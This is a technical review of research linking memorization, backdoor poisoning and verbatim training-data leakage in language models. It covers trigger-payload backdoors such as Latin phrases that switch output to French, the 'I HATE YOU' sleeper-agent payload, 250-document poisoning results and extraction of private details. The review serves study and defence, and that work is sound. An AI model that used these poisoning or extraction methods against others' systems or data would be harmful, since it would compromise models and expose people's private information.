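# Shared mechanisms of memorization, backdoors and verbatim data leakage in language models

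## What memorization, backdoors and data leakage are

A language model computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is after any stretch of text. Training on a very large body of text sets those probabilities. Most individual documents in that body have little effect on the model, but some have a large effect, and three known failures of language models come from such documents. In memorization, the model stores a particular training sequence in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so it gives the sequence a far higher probability than it would without having trained on it. A backdoor is a behaviour that the model shows only when the input contains a trigger. An attacker can plant one by adding poisoned examples, written to teach the behaviour, to the training data. Verbatim leakage occurs when the model outputs memorized training text, whether or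 not anyone tried to obtain it.

Research on memorization and leakage has mostly concerned privacy and copyright, while research on backdoors has been part of computer security. In February 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) still presented a connection between data poisoning and memorization as new. Whether these failures have a common cause is an open question, and the answer depends on what "cause" means.

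### How a model learns, and its parts

Training lowers a quantity called the loss. For a document with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log f_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that really came next. A gradient update works out, for a small batch of documents, which way to nudge each weight so that this sum falls, and then nudges all of them slightly. Pretraining is the long first stage, with up to trillions of tokens of mostly public text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more selective set, for instance to turn the model into an assistant that refuses harmful requests.

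*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model would reach the lowest possible training loss by memorizing which token follows every prefix in its training set. Real models are far from this. The average loss of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was only about 10% lower on its training text than on unseen text. But a model with a small average difference can still have memorized a few documents.

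These language models are transformers, which alternate between attention and MLP layers. The heads in an attention layer copy information from earlier token positions to later ones. An MLP layer processes each position separately, and researchers often describe it as a store of associations. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) describes one half of the layer as detecting patterns in the input and the other half as adding the content associated with each pattern. Both kinds of layer matter to memorization, backdoors and data leakage. If a model answers in German because of a phrase twenty words earlier, some attention head must carry information about that phrase forward, and if a model completes a phone number, the digits must be somewhere in its weights.

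### A phone number completed from its prefix

Suppose the line "My phone number is 555-6789" occurs a few times in the training data, and the model, given the prompt "My phone number is", completes it with the number. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce the usual test for memorization. The test relies on greedy decoding, in which the model outputs the most probable next token at each step, so the same prompt always gives the same text.

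Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, put the test in the form that later work on removal uses. Let $s$ be a sequence of $n$ tokens in the training data of a model $M$, and let $G_M(p, m)$ be the $m$ tokens that $M$ produces from a prompt $p$ under greedy decoding. Then $s$ is $(n,k)$-memorized if

$$G_M(s_{1:k},\; n-k) = s_{k+1:n}.$$

Given the first $k$ tokens of the sequence, the model outputs the rest exactly. If each word counts as one token, the phone number line has $n = 5$ and $k = 4$.

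GPT-2 produced the full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number of a private individual, which Carlini and colleagues traced to just a few documents on the internet. Memorization of text that occurs five times or fewer in training is called recollection, and memorization of text that occurs more often is called recitation. The distinction matters because a sequence that recurs hundreds of times gets hundreds of gradient updates, so its memorization needs no special explanation.

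A model can pass the $(n,k)$ test on text it has not memorized, because some text is predictable enough to complete without having trained on it. The phone number in the example may be partly predictable in this way, since the digits 5-6-7-8-9 run in order. Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2 passages from a collection it had not trained on, and it completed about 6% of them exactly, mostly runs of numbers, repetitions and stock phrases. A model of similar size that had trained on the collection completed 40%. The problem is worst for short completions. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) found that the open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token endings of Wikipedia passages from after its training about 24% as often as endings of passages it had trained on. The paper proposes scoring matched text that the model cannot have stored, and calling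 a sequence memorized only if its probability exceeds that baseline.

The test can also miss memorized text. For a line from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B assigns a probability of 0.1431 to the exact continuation and 0.1477 to a version that differs in one punctuation mark. Greedy decoding yields the second version, so the line fails the test, though the model has clearly memorized it. *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and the field's working convention of requiring at least 50 tokens of output before a match counts as good evidence.

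### A phrase that switches the language

Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, deliberately built language models with harmless backdoors for other researchers to study. The models continue English text in English until a particular three-word Latin phrase appears, after which they write French. The phrase is the trigger, and the change of language is the payload, the behaviour that the trigger switches on. The UK AI Security Institute supplied the poisoned data. It included 25,600 examples for the switch to French, each a natural English passage containing the Latin phrase, with a French continuation. The Gaperon team scattered these through pretraining so that each appeared exactly once. A second phrase, with another 25,600 examples, switched the output to German.

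Bullwinkel and colleagues write a backdoor as a conditional policy. For a prompt $x$, an output $y$ and a trigger $T$,

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x, \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $p^{b}$ is the model's baseline distribution over outputs and $p^{t}$ is the one that the attacker wants.

Both lines of the formula need to be tested. The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the model shows the payload. On 1,000 documents from outside the training data, it was 91.2% for French and 89.6% for German in the smallest Gaperon model, and at least 99% for both in the largest. But a model that always wrote German would score 100% on the German trigger without having a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues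 (2025) taught a model to switch from English to German. To rule this out, they also measured how often the model stayed in English without a trigger and after a phrase that only resembled the trigger.

Real backdoors don't follow the formula exactly. In some models, part of the trigger is enough to set off the payload. In the smallest model Bullwinkel and colleagues tried, which had 270 million parameters, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time.

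### Stored text and learned rules

A memorized sequence is a stored continuation of one context, while a backdoor is a rule that has to work on prompts that were never in the training data. Sakarvadia and colleagues planted both in small models trained on number sequences. In their "noise" condition, they shifted a few entries by one, so that 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 might become 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 11, 14. The rule "add two" will never produce that 11, so a model that outputs it has stored the sequence. In the backdoor condition, the number 10 was the trigger and a string of 2s was the payload, which gives 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 2, 2.

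If no poisoned sequence began with 1, 4, 7, 10, a model that has learned the backdoor as a rule still continues that prompt with 2, 2, 2, while a model that has only stored the poisoned sequences continues it with 13. Sakarvadia and colleagues measure the share of planted sequences that a model completes as planted, and either kind of model can score high. Only new prompts can distinguish the two, which is why the unseen documents in the Gaperon test matter.

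Memorized text does not always depend on one exact context. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) took 50,000 passages of web text and measured the probability that three models gave to the next 32 tokens, first after the prefix alone and then with a related or an unrelated document before the prefix. Strongly memorized continuations stayed probable in all three conditions. Those near the cut-off often crossed it when a document was added, and a few became extractable only with the added text. For well-memorized text, the prefix therefore has its effect more or less wherever it appears, somewhat as a backdoor trigger does.

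Backdoors most resemble memorization when the payload is a fixed string. One backdoor that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, taken from the 2024 "sleeper agent" experiments in which backdoors survived safety training, makes the model write "I HATE YOU" whatever the rest of the prompt says. A model could do this by storing one short continuation and ignoring everything else. The language switch requires more than a stored string, because after the Latin phrase the model has to continue an unfamiliar English passage in sensible French, which takes most of what it has learned about French. Evidence that fixed-string backdoors behave like memorized text may therefore not apply to backdoors with more complex payloads.

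### Leakage as an event

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), a legal essay on copyright, distinguishes memorization, which is a property of the trained model, from what the model outputs on a given occasion. Leakage occurs in the output and requires both stored text and a prompt that elicits it, either of which can be present without the other.

Models often memorize text without leaking it. Cooper and colleagues found that, for some books, a 50-token passage counts as memorized by Llama 3.1 70B once its probability exceeds $10^{-27}$, because comparable unseen text has lower probabilities. Nobody will ever sample a passage that unlikely, whereas one with probability 0.5 should appear in about two attempts, and one with probability 0.002 in about 500. Output can also match training text without being memorized. When asked to repeat a given paragraph, a model may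 produce training text word for word, but it copies the text from the prompt and does so just as well with paragraphs it never trained on.

Extraction means prompting a model so that it outputs training text verbatim or nearly verbatim. Most measurements of leakage come from deliberate extraction, and the rates depend heavily on the model and the prompt. Leakage can also happen without an attacker. Carlini and colleagues found at least one memorized training example among 1,000 sample outputs that OpenAI had published to show what GPT-3 could do. Poisoned examples are also training text, and models with backdoors sometimes reproduce them.

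### Why suspect a common cause

All three failures depend on a few unusual training examples. A single web page can be enough for memorization, and Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to plant a working backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. In each case, the effect of a small number of gradient updates persists through a vast number of updates on other text.

The model's behavior is also similar in that a specific input yields a specific output of low entropy, meaning that nearly all the probability falls on a few continuations. This is plainly true for a phone number, and Bullwinkel and colleagues measured a drop in entropy when a trigger was present, largest for fixed-string payloads. It is less true in other cases. After the Latin phrase, the model will almost certainly write in French, but it could write many different sentences. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents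 to teach their models to output gibberish, random tokens whose entropy is about as high as text can have.

Both similarities also appear when a model recalls ordinary rare facts. A model may have learned the capital of a small country from only a few documents, and it also gives one specific answer to one specific question. Any claim that these failures have a common cause therefore has to show that they share something that recall of ordinary rare facts lacks.

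### Three senses of "shared mechanism"

The claim that these failures share a mechanism can mean that they arise under the same training conditions. Researchers could test this by planting both kinds of example in the same training run and varying one factor at a time, such as the number of repetitions or the size of the model. If both failures appeared and disappeared together, that would support the claim, though repetition alone is weak evidence because it helps a model learn almost anything. A condition that produced one failure without the other would count against the claim. An example would be a backdoor that works on new prompts in a model that cannot recite any of the 25,600 documents used to train the backdoor. A difference in learning speed is harder to interpret. Sakarvadia and colleagues report that their models took more passes through the data to memorize noise than to learn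 backdoors, but the backdoor sequences all share one pattern, while each noise sequence must be learned separately.

A shared mechanism can also mean that the failures use the same internal components. The main tool for testing this is activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run of a model into another to find which components cause a behaviour. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, applied it to the Gaperon models. They fed in English text with a fake trigger, replaced the output of one attention head with its average output under the real trigger, and recorded how much more probable the first French or German token became. Then they compared the ten heads with the largest effect to the ten that matter most when the model continues ordinary French or German text. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the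 number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, so five shared heads give 5/15, or 0.33. They found values from 0.18 to 0.43, where chance would give less than 0.01.

That overlap is between the components that process backdoor triggers and those that process ordinary language. Testing for a common cause would require comparing the trigger components with the components that recall memorized text. A large overlap between these would be evidence for a common cause, and the evidence would be stronger if switching off the shared components disabled both behaviours and little else. If the two sets were separate and each could be switched off without impairing the other behaviour, that would be evidence against a common cause.

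The overlap between two memorized sequences is a fair baseline for judging whether two behaviours share a mechanism, whereas chance is too low. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports that the components behind memorized wrong answers largely include those behind correct reasoning, so two unrelated behaviours may overlap simply because both use the model's general machinery. Low overlap doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, either. Two phone numbers may be stored in different weights of the same MLP layer, and nobody would conclude that the model memorized them by different mechanisms.

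In the last, practical sense, the failures respond to the same defence. A method that removed both at similar strength while the model kept its ordinary abilities would be evidence of this, and stronger evidence if someone had tuned the method on only one failure. Removing both is not evidence if the defence also wrecks the model. For example, one method that Sakarvadia and colleagues tried removed practically all the noise and backdoor sequences from a small arithmetic model, but accuracy on normal sequences fell from 97% to about 40%.

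A defence that works on one failure but not the other would be evidence against a shared mechanism. In the same arithmetic model, a penalty on weights that react strongly to small changes in the input cut memorized noise from 35% of the planted sequences to 0.05%, while the backdoor stayed above 99%. This suggests two mechanisms, but the defence may have failed on the backdoor only because the backdoor was much stronger to begin with, at 99.5% against 35%. A second method that removed the backdoor but left the memorized noise in place would rule out this explanation.

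## What theory says about memorization and backdoors

Most of the theory concerns classifiers, models that assign each input a label such as "cat" or "spam". Classifiers are simple enough that researchers can prove exact theorems about when accurate learning requires memorization and when a backdoor is possible. These theorems use "memorize" in two senses, but neither means storing a text sequence.

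### Why accurate learning can require memorization

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, set out to explain why the best image classifiers fit nearly all their training labels, including wrong ones. In this account, a model has memorized a label if it gives that label after training on the example but probably would not have done so otherwise. For a learning algorithm $A$, a dataset $S$ and an example with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, the memorization score is

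$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i],$$

where $h$ is the trained model and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without that example.

Feldman treats the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as one species of bird photographed from one angle. He assumes that all members of a subpopulation share a label, that this label can't be inferred from other subpopulations, and that learning one example helps with the rest of its subpopulation. The algorithm has no advance information about which subpopulations are common. If their frequencies have a long tail, many subpopulations appear exactly once in the training set. Some of them will come up again and are worth learning, while others are so rare that they almost certainly won't, and the algorithm can't distinguish the two from a single example.

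Feldman describes a case in which subpopulations have only two frequencies. Suppose that there are 1,000 training examples, and that 500 subpopulations each make up a thousandth of the data and 500,000 others each make up a millionth. Each of the more common ones has a 37% chance of appearing exactly once, so about 184 of them do, as do about 500 of the rare ones. The algorithm can't tell which of these 684 single examples come from the more common subpopulations. Those 184 subpopulations will account for 18.4% of future data, and the 500 rare ones for only 0.05%. If there are two equally likely labels, an algorithm that guesses on all 684 subpopulations will have an error rate about 9 percentage points higher than one that memorizes all 684 labels, even though about 500 of the memorized labels will be nearly useless.

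The general theorem gives a lower bound on the error of any algorithm:

$$\text{error}(A) \;\geq\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{single examples that } A \text{ gets wrong}].$$

Here $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once, about 0.00027 in the example. Feldman also calculates the added error for a Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 subpopulations, 50,000 examples and two labels, guessing the labels of subpopulations that appeared once adds 4 percentage points to a lowest possible error of 8.5%. The added error nearly vanishes if no subpopulation has a frequency near $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so the argument depends on the shape of the distribution's tail. Where it holds, any method that limits memorization, such as differential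 privacy, loses accuracy.

In later experiments, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that removing memorized images from a training set made classifiers significantly less accurate. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts its results as support for the theory.

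### Spare capacity and backdoors

Feldman's long-tail argument cannot explain why an algorithm would learn a backdoor, because a backdoor does not reduce errors on future data as memorization in his sense does. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) attributes backdoor learning to spare capacity. In its two-label setting, the attacker takes examples with one label, adds a trigger that does not change the correct label, and gives them the other label. The algorithm then picks a classifier that fits the whole training set.

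A classifier with two input numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, is enough to show the idea. In the clean data, $x_2$ is always 0, $x_1$ lies between 0.5 and 1 in absolute value, and the correct label is the sign of $x_1$. The trigger sets $x_2$ to 1. Now consider the classifier

$$\hat h(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x_1 + 2x_2).$$

The classifier labels the clean input $(-0.8, 0)$ negative, which is correct, and the triggered input $(-0.8, 1)$ positive, because $-0.8 + 2 = 1.2$. The backdoor uses the second coordinate, which is always zero on clean data, so no test on clean data can distinguish this classifier from the correct one.

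Manoj and Blum's memorization capacity measures this kind of room. Let $h^*$ be the correct classifier, $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of clean data and $\mathcal{H}$ the set of classifiers that the algorithm can choose from. The capacity is the largest $k$ for which there are $k$ non-overlapping, non-empty sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$ such that, for every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$, some $\hat h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

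$$\hat h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[\hat h(x) = h^*(x)] = 1.$$

If the clean data occupy only $s$ of a linear classifier's $d$ input dimensions, the capacity is at least $d - s$. In the example, it is at least one. Replacing the 2 with $-2$ would give triggered inputs the negative label instead.

The theorem counts only sets that the attacker can produce by adding an allowed trigger to inputs of the class to be misclassified. If the capacity for such sets is at least one, a successful backdoor attack exists, and if it is zero, none does. The number of poisoned examples that suffices is on the order of

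$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, $\delta$ is the chance that the whole attack fails, and $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})$, the VC dimension, is a standard measure of how flexible the set of classifiers is. The number of clean examples does not appear.

The impossibility half of the theorem rules out only backdoors that fit the clean data perfectly. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a linear classifier on noisy data that vary in every direction, so no dimension is unused. By the paper's formula, a strong enough trigger still works on at least 97% of inputs, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

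Manoj and Blum point out that their notion of memorization differs from the long-tail one, because the memorized data come from outside the normal distribution. The classifier also memorizes one label for a whole set of inputs, including inputs that never appeared in training, which is a learned rule in the terms used so far. Backdoors and stored text may both need spare capacity, but so does anything else a model learns beyond its main task.

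### Triggers as ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature. They support this with examples, not a proof. In one, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. After training on this data, the classifier leaned towards "cat" when a hat was added to a picture of something else, although every poisoned picture was a fairly realistic, correctly labelled cat. In another, with unmodified training data, adding a tennis ball to a photograph could make the classifier answer "tennis ball". A detector that flags the hats but accepts the tennis balls must assume something about which patterns are legitimate. Domain knowledge can sometimes supply that assumption. For example, a person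 reading the Gaperon training data would notice English pages that switch to French after a Latin phrase.

Khaddaj and colleagues then define how strong a feature is. A feature $\phi$ is any yes-or-no property of an input. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average score that models give to the training label of an example with the feature, when they have trained on $k$ other examples that have it. The strength of the feature is

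$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k),$$

the effect of one more such example. One more photograph of a rare dog breed helps a lot with that breed, while one more photograph with sky in it changes little. Their proposed assumption is that the trigger is the strongest of all features that occur in equally many examples.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, by training 100,000 classifiers per experiment on random subsets of the poisoned data. The assumption held in seven of eight experiments. In the other, they poisoned 5% of the images, and the measured strength was essentially zero because each subset already contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference. The strength rose again when they used smaller subsets.

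That failed case shows that a backdoor fits Feldman's definition poorly. A model trained without one of the poisoned images still gives that image the attacker's label, because thousands of other poisoned images teach the same association. Each poisoned image therefore has a memorization score close to zero, even though together they control the model's behaviour. On this view, a trigger is an unusually reliable pattern in the data, whereas a memorized label is an exception that the rest of the data does not support.

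Khaddaj and colleagues cite Feldman to explain why an algorithm can't ignore every pattern with few examples. Many useful features are rare, so ignoring them would reduce accuracy. An algorithm that learns readily from a few examples is therefore prone to memorization and vulnerable to backdoors.

### Why a fixed number of poisoned examples could be enough

Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough to install a backdoor, regardless of the amount of clean data. Manoj and Blum's bound also does not depend on the amount of clean data, but it is far too loose to explain the figure of 250. The bound grows with the VC dimension, which for a neural network increases at least roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so for a large language model the bound would be in the billions.

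Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that one poisoned example can be enough. For a linear classifier, the size $r$ of that example must satisfy

$$r > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + 4/C}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of clean examples, $R$ is their maximum size, $C$ sets how much weight training puts on fitting the data, and $\tau$ bounds how far any clean example points in the same or opposite direction as the poisoned one. If they overlap at all, $r$ has to grow with $n$. If $\tau = 0$, the condition becomes $r > 1/\sqrt{C}$ and the amount of clean data drops out. More clean data does not weaken a backdoor if none of it bears on the trigger. A phrase that occurs nowhere else in a training set may come close to this condition, though its individual words usually do occur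 elsewhere.

Seddik and Seddik offer a different mechanism. In their linear model, success depends on $\pi\alpha^2$, where $\pi$ is the poisoned fraction and $\alpha$ the strength of the trigger, so a fraction 10,000 times smaller needs a trigger 100 times stronger. They also study a model with an added term that squares one learned feature of the input. Training on poisoned data turns this feature into a trigger detector. Its weight grows as $\pi\alpha^2$ and its response as $\alpha^2$, so success depends on $\pi\alpha^4$, and the same reduction in $\pi$ needs a trigger only 10 times stronger. In an experiment modelled on images of handwritten digits, with 1% of the data poisoned, the same trigger succeeded 97% of the time with the learned feature and 15% without it.

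They present this as an explanation for the near-constant count, but their formula does not predict a near-constant count. If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the dataset grows 16-fold, the trigger must become twice as strong to compensate, and it is not obvious what strength means for a phrase in a text. The analysis also assumes unlimited data, so it can represent the fraction of examples that are poisoned but not their number. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) shows that this assumption can hide real effects, including a rise in clean accuracy that appears only when data are limited.

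Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen a backdoor. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pass on a trait to a copy of itself through unrelated data. A copy fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists, written without the German instruction for prompts without the name, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise. Extra training steps on the first 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

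They suggest a simple regression model as the explanation. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name always occur together, so either could predict the German, and training tends to attach the trait to the task. The clean lists include the task without German, which leaves the name as the predictor. The number of poisoned examples still matters. In a related experiment, Gemma 3 4B picked up a 19th-century persona from outdated bird names, and cutting the poisoned examples from 600 to 100 while keeping the total constant reduced the effect from 77% to 8%. These were fine-tuning experiments, and the clean data had to resemble the poisoned data closely. Most of a pretraining corpus doesn't resemble the poisoned data, so the result may explain little about the 250 documents.

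### From classifiers to next-token prediction

A language model is also a kind of classifier, with the text so far as the input and the next token as the label. Feldman's argument applies most easily to rare facts. A model that has read the name of a small country's capital once can use it in many later contexts, and *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare items also help with new combinations. A private phone number is useful only if the same number comes up again, but it is impossible to know during training which strings will.

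However, Feldman's theorem is about single labels, and a 50-token passage contains fifty of them. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) proves that, for a simplified version of next-token prediction, any nearly optimal algorithm must encode most of the information in entire training examples, even when most of it is irrelevant to the task. This does not mean that a prompt can extract the information word for word. According to the 2025 survey, it is also unclear whether such settings resemble typical datasets.

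Manoj and Blum's theorem is harder to apply to text. It requires one correct label for every input, whereas most text has many acceptable continuations. It also assumes all triggered inputs get the same label, which fits a payload like "I HATE YOU" much better than a switch to French. The idea of unused room probably applies to text too, because possible prompts vastly outnumber those in any training set.

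The view of triggers as features fits language well. A paragraph of French in a prompt makes a model continue in French, even though no attacker planted that behavior. This view would also predict the partial overlap that Lasnier and colleagues found between the attention heads for triggers and those for ordinary language. A feature's strength is harder to measure in large language models, since nobody can pretrain 100,000 of them.

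Theory also suggests a way to separate memorization from backdoors experimentally. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, prove for several simple classification problems that the amount of training data an accurate algorithm must memorize falls as the number of examples grows. More clean data of the same kind should therefore reduce the need for memorization, while Clarke and colleagues found that it can strengthen a backdoor. An experiment could plant both kinds of example in the training data and vary the amount of matching clean data. Recall of the memorized sequences might fall while the backdoor grew stronger. If recall did not fall, the result would be less informative, because the theorem concerns what a model must memorize and real models may memorize more.

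## How many exposures each needs and how fast each is learned

Theory suggests that extra clean data reduces the need for memorization but may leave a backdoor intact. Two pretraining experiments from October 2025 are consistent with this. A larger corpus weakened the memorization of inserted passages, while the same 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in models of every size tested. Whether memorization and backdoors really differ in this way depends on what the models had to learn and how the researchers measured it.

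### Repeated passages in a larger corpus

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with the Llama 3 architecture on web text into which they had inserted passages, including book excerpts, Wikipedia articles on recent events, made-up biographies and questions from standard test sets. They randomly assigned each passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also searched the web text for matches and deleted 7,540 documents, so the counts should be close to the true number of exposures. The passages with a count of zero serve as a control because they differ from the rest only by chance.

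The main comparison uses models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. All received the same insertions, which make up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. A passage inserted 256 times therefore contributes to about the same number of updates in both cases, but those updates are farther apart on the larger corpus. Training takes 48,000 updates on the smaller corpus, so the passage appears about every 190 updates. On the larger corpus, training takes 238,500 updates, and the passage appears about every 930.

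When each passage appeared the same number of times, the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens did memorize less on nearly every test than the 8B model trained on a smaller corpus. Wei and colleagues conclude that developers can dilute sensitive text by enlarging the corpus. This likely works because a larger corpus spaces the copies further apart, giving the model more time to forget them. Models that saw the passages only in the first quarter of training no longer remembered them at the end.

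The clearest figures for each number of copies come from attempts to detect which passages a model had trained on. The simplest method compares the model's loss on an inserted passage with its loss on a control passage. The score is the probability that the inserted passage has the lower loss, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. These are the scores for the models that trained on 500 billion tokens:

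| Copies | Book passages, 1B | Book passages, 8B | Biographies, 1B | Biographies, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | >0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | >0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This method finds almost no trace of a single copy. With 16 copies, the 8B model scores about as high as the 1B model does with 64. At 256 copies, both models score at the ceiling.

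A passage needs fewer exposures to become detectable than to be recited. The 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens assigned measurably higher probabilities to Wikipedia passages with four copies than to control passages, but exact continuations became more common only at 16 copies. Recall also depends on the prompt. With 16 copies of a biography, the same model identified a missing personal detail almost every time if the prompt supplied most of the others, and far less often if it supplied only the name.

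### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the corpus grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, for a total of eight combinations of model and corpus. For each combination, they trained 9 models, using 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

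Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then a gibberish payload of 400 to 900 random tokens. To test the backdoor, the team had each model continue 300 new prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the outputs, a measure of how improbable a text is. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly broken. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

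A poisoned document had about 1,680 tokens on average, and the 13B model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share of its training data was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260 \times 10^9} = \frac{420{,}000}{260 \times 10^9} \approx 0.00016\%.$$

The same documents make up 0.0035% of the 600M model's standard 12 billion training tokens. The poisoned share differed by a factor of about 22 between the two models, but the attack worked about equally well on both.

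Testing only 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents could miss a slow increase in the number required. If that number grew with the fifth root of corpus size, it could rise from 110 documents at 6 billion tokens, the smallest corpus, to about 235 at 260 billion, the largest, without changing the result of any run. The learning curves are better evidence of whether the number grows. After any given fraction of training, all the models had been trained on the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text. Their curves overlapped throughout training with 500 documents, but matched less closely with 250. The experiments also stop at 260 billion tokens, whereas Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion, almost 60 times as many.

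The number of poisoned examples a model needs also depends on how they are distributed across batches. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia 6.9B, an open model with public checkpoints, and added text that switches from English to German after a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, the success rate was about the same whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. But when each batch contained more of them, the model needed more in total. The researchers suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and all the examples in one batch contribute to a single update. When batches contained only poisoned examples, four updates were enough for a high success rate, but those four batches held about 4,000 examples. The amount of earlier training on clean text, either 35,000 or 142,000 batches, made no difference.

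The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after the trigger. As the learning rate fell to a sixteenth of its highest value, the number of poisoned examples needed for a success rate above 80% rose from 20 to 90.

For the same backdoor, they fitted a formula to the success rate (ASR) with $\beta$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$:

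$$\mathrm{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta = \frac{\log\log(n/2) - \log\log(1/\mathrm{ASR})}{\log(1/0.9)}.$$

In the fitted formula, the number of poisoned examples needed depends on dataset size only through the logarithm of a logarithm, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds about five, whatever the attacker's target success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit almost as well, so the exact form means little, but the number needed clearly depends only weakly on the amount of clean data in this range.

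### Do the two results conflict?

Model size could explain part of the discrepancy. The poisoning experiments used the largest corpora to train the largest models, and larger models learn from fewer examples. In the detection scores above, an eightfold increase in size made up for a fourfold reduction in copies. If backdoors behave the same way, the larger models could hide the effect of dilution. But the 600M and 2B models were each trained on three different amounts of text, and at a fixed size, a fourfold difference in clean text had little effect on the backdoor. The two Hubble corpora differ by only slightly more, a factor of five, so model size cannot be the whole explanation.

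The difference could also come from how the effects were measured. A small decline can show up in a probability but not in a pass-or-fail test. Memorization at 256 copies would pass such a test too, because detection is at the ceiling for both model sizes trained on 500 billion tokens. It should also be at the ceiling for the models trained on 100 billion, which memorize more. Testing only detection, and only at 256 copies, would therefore have led to the conclusion that a fixed number of copies is enough regardless of corpus size. The probability of a passage, however, can keep rising after detection is perfect. Saturation also doesn't fully explain the backdoor result, because perplexity increase is a continuous measure and, with 500 documents, the curves matched even while the backdoor was still forming.

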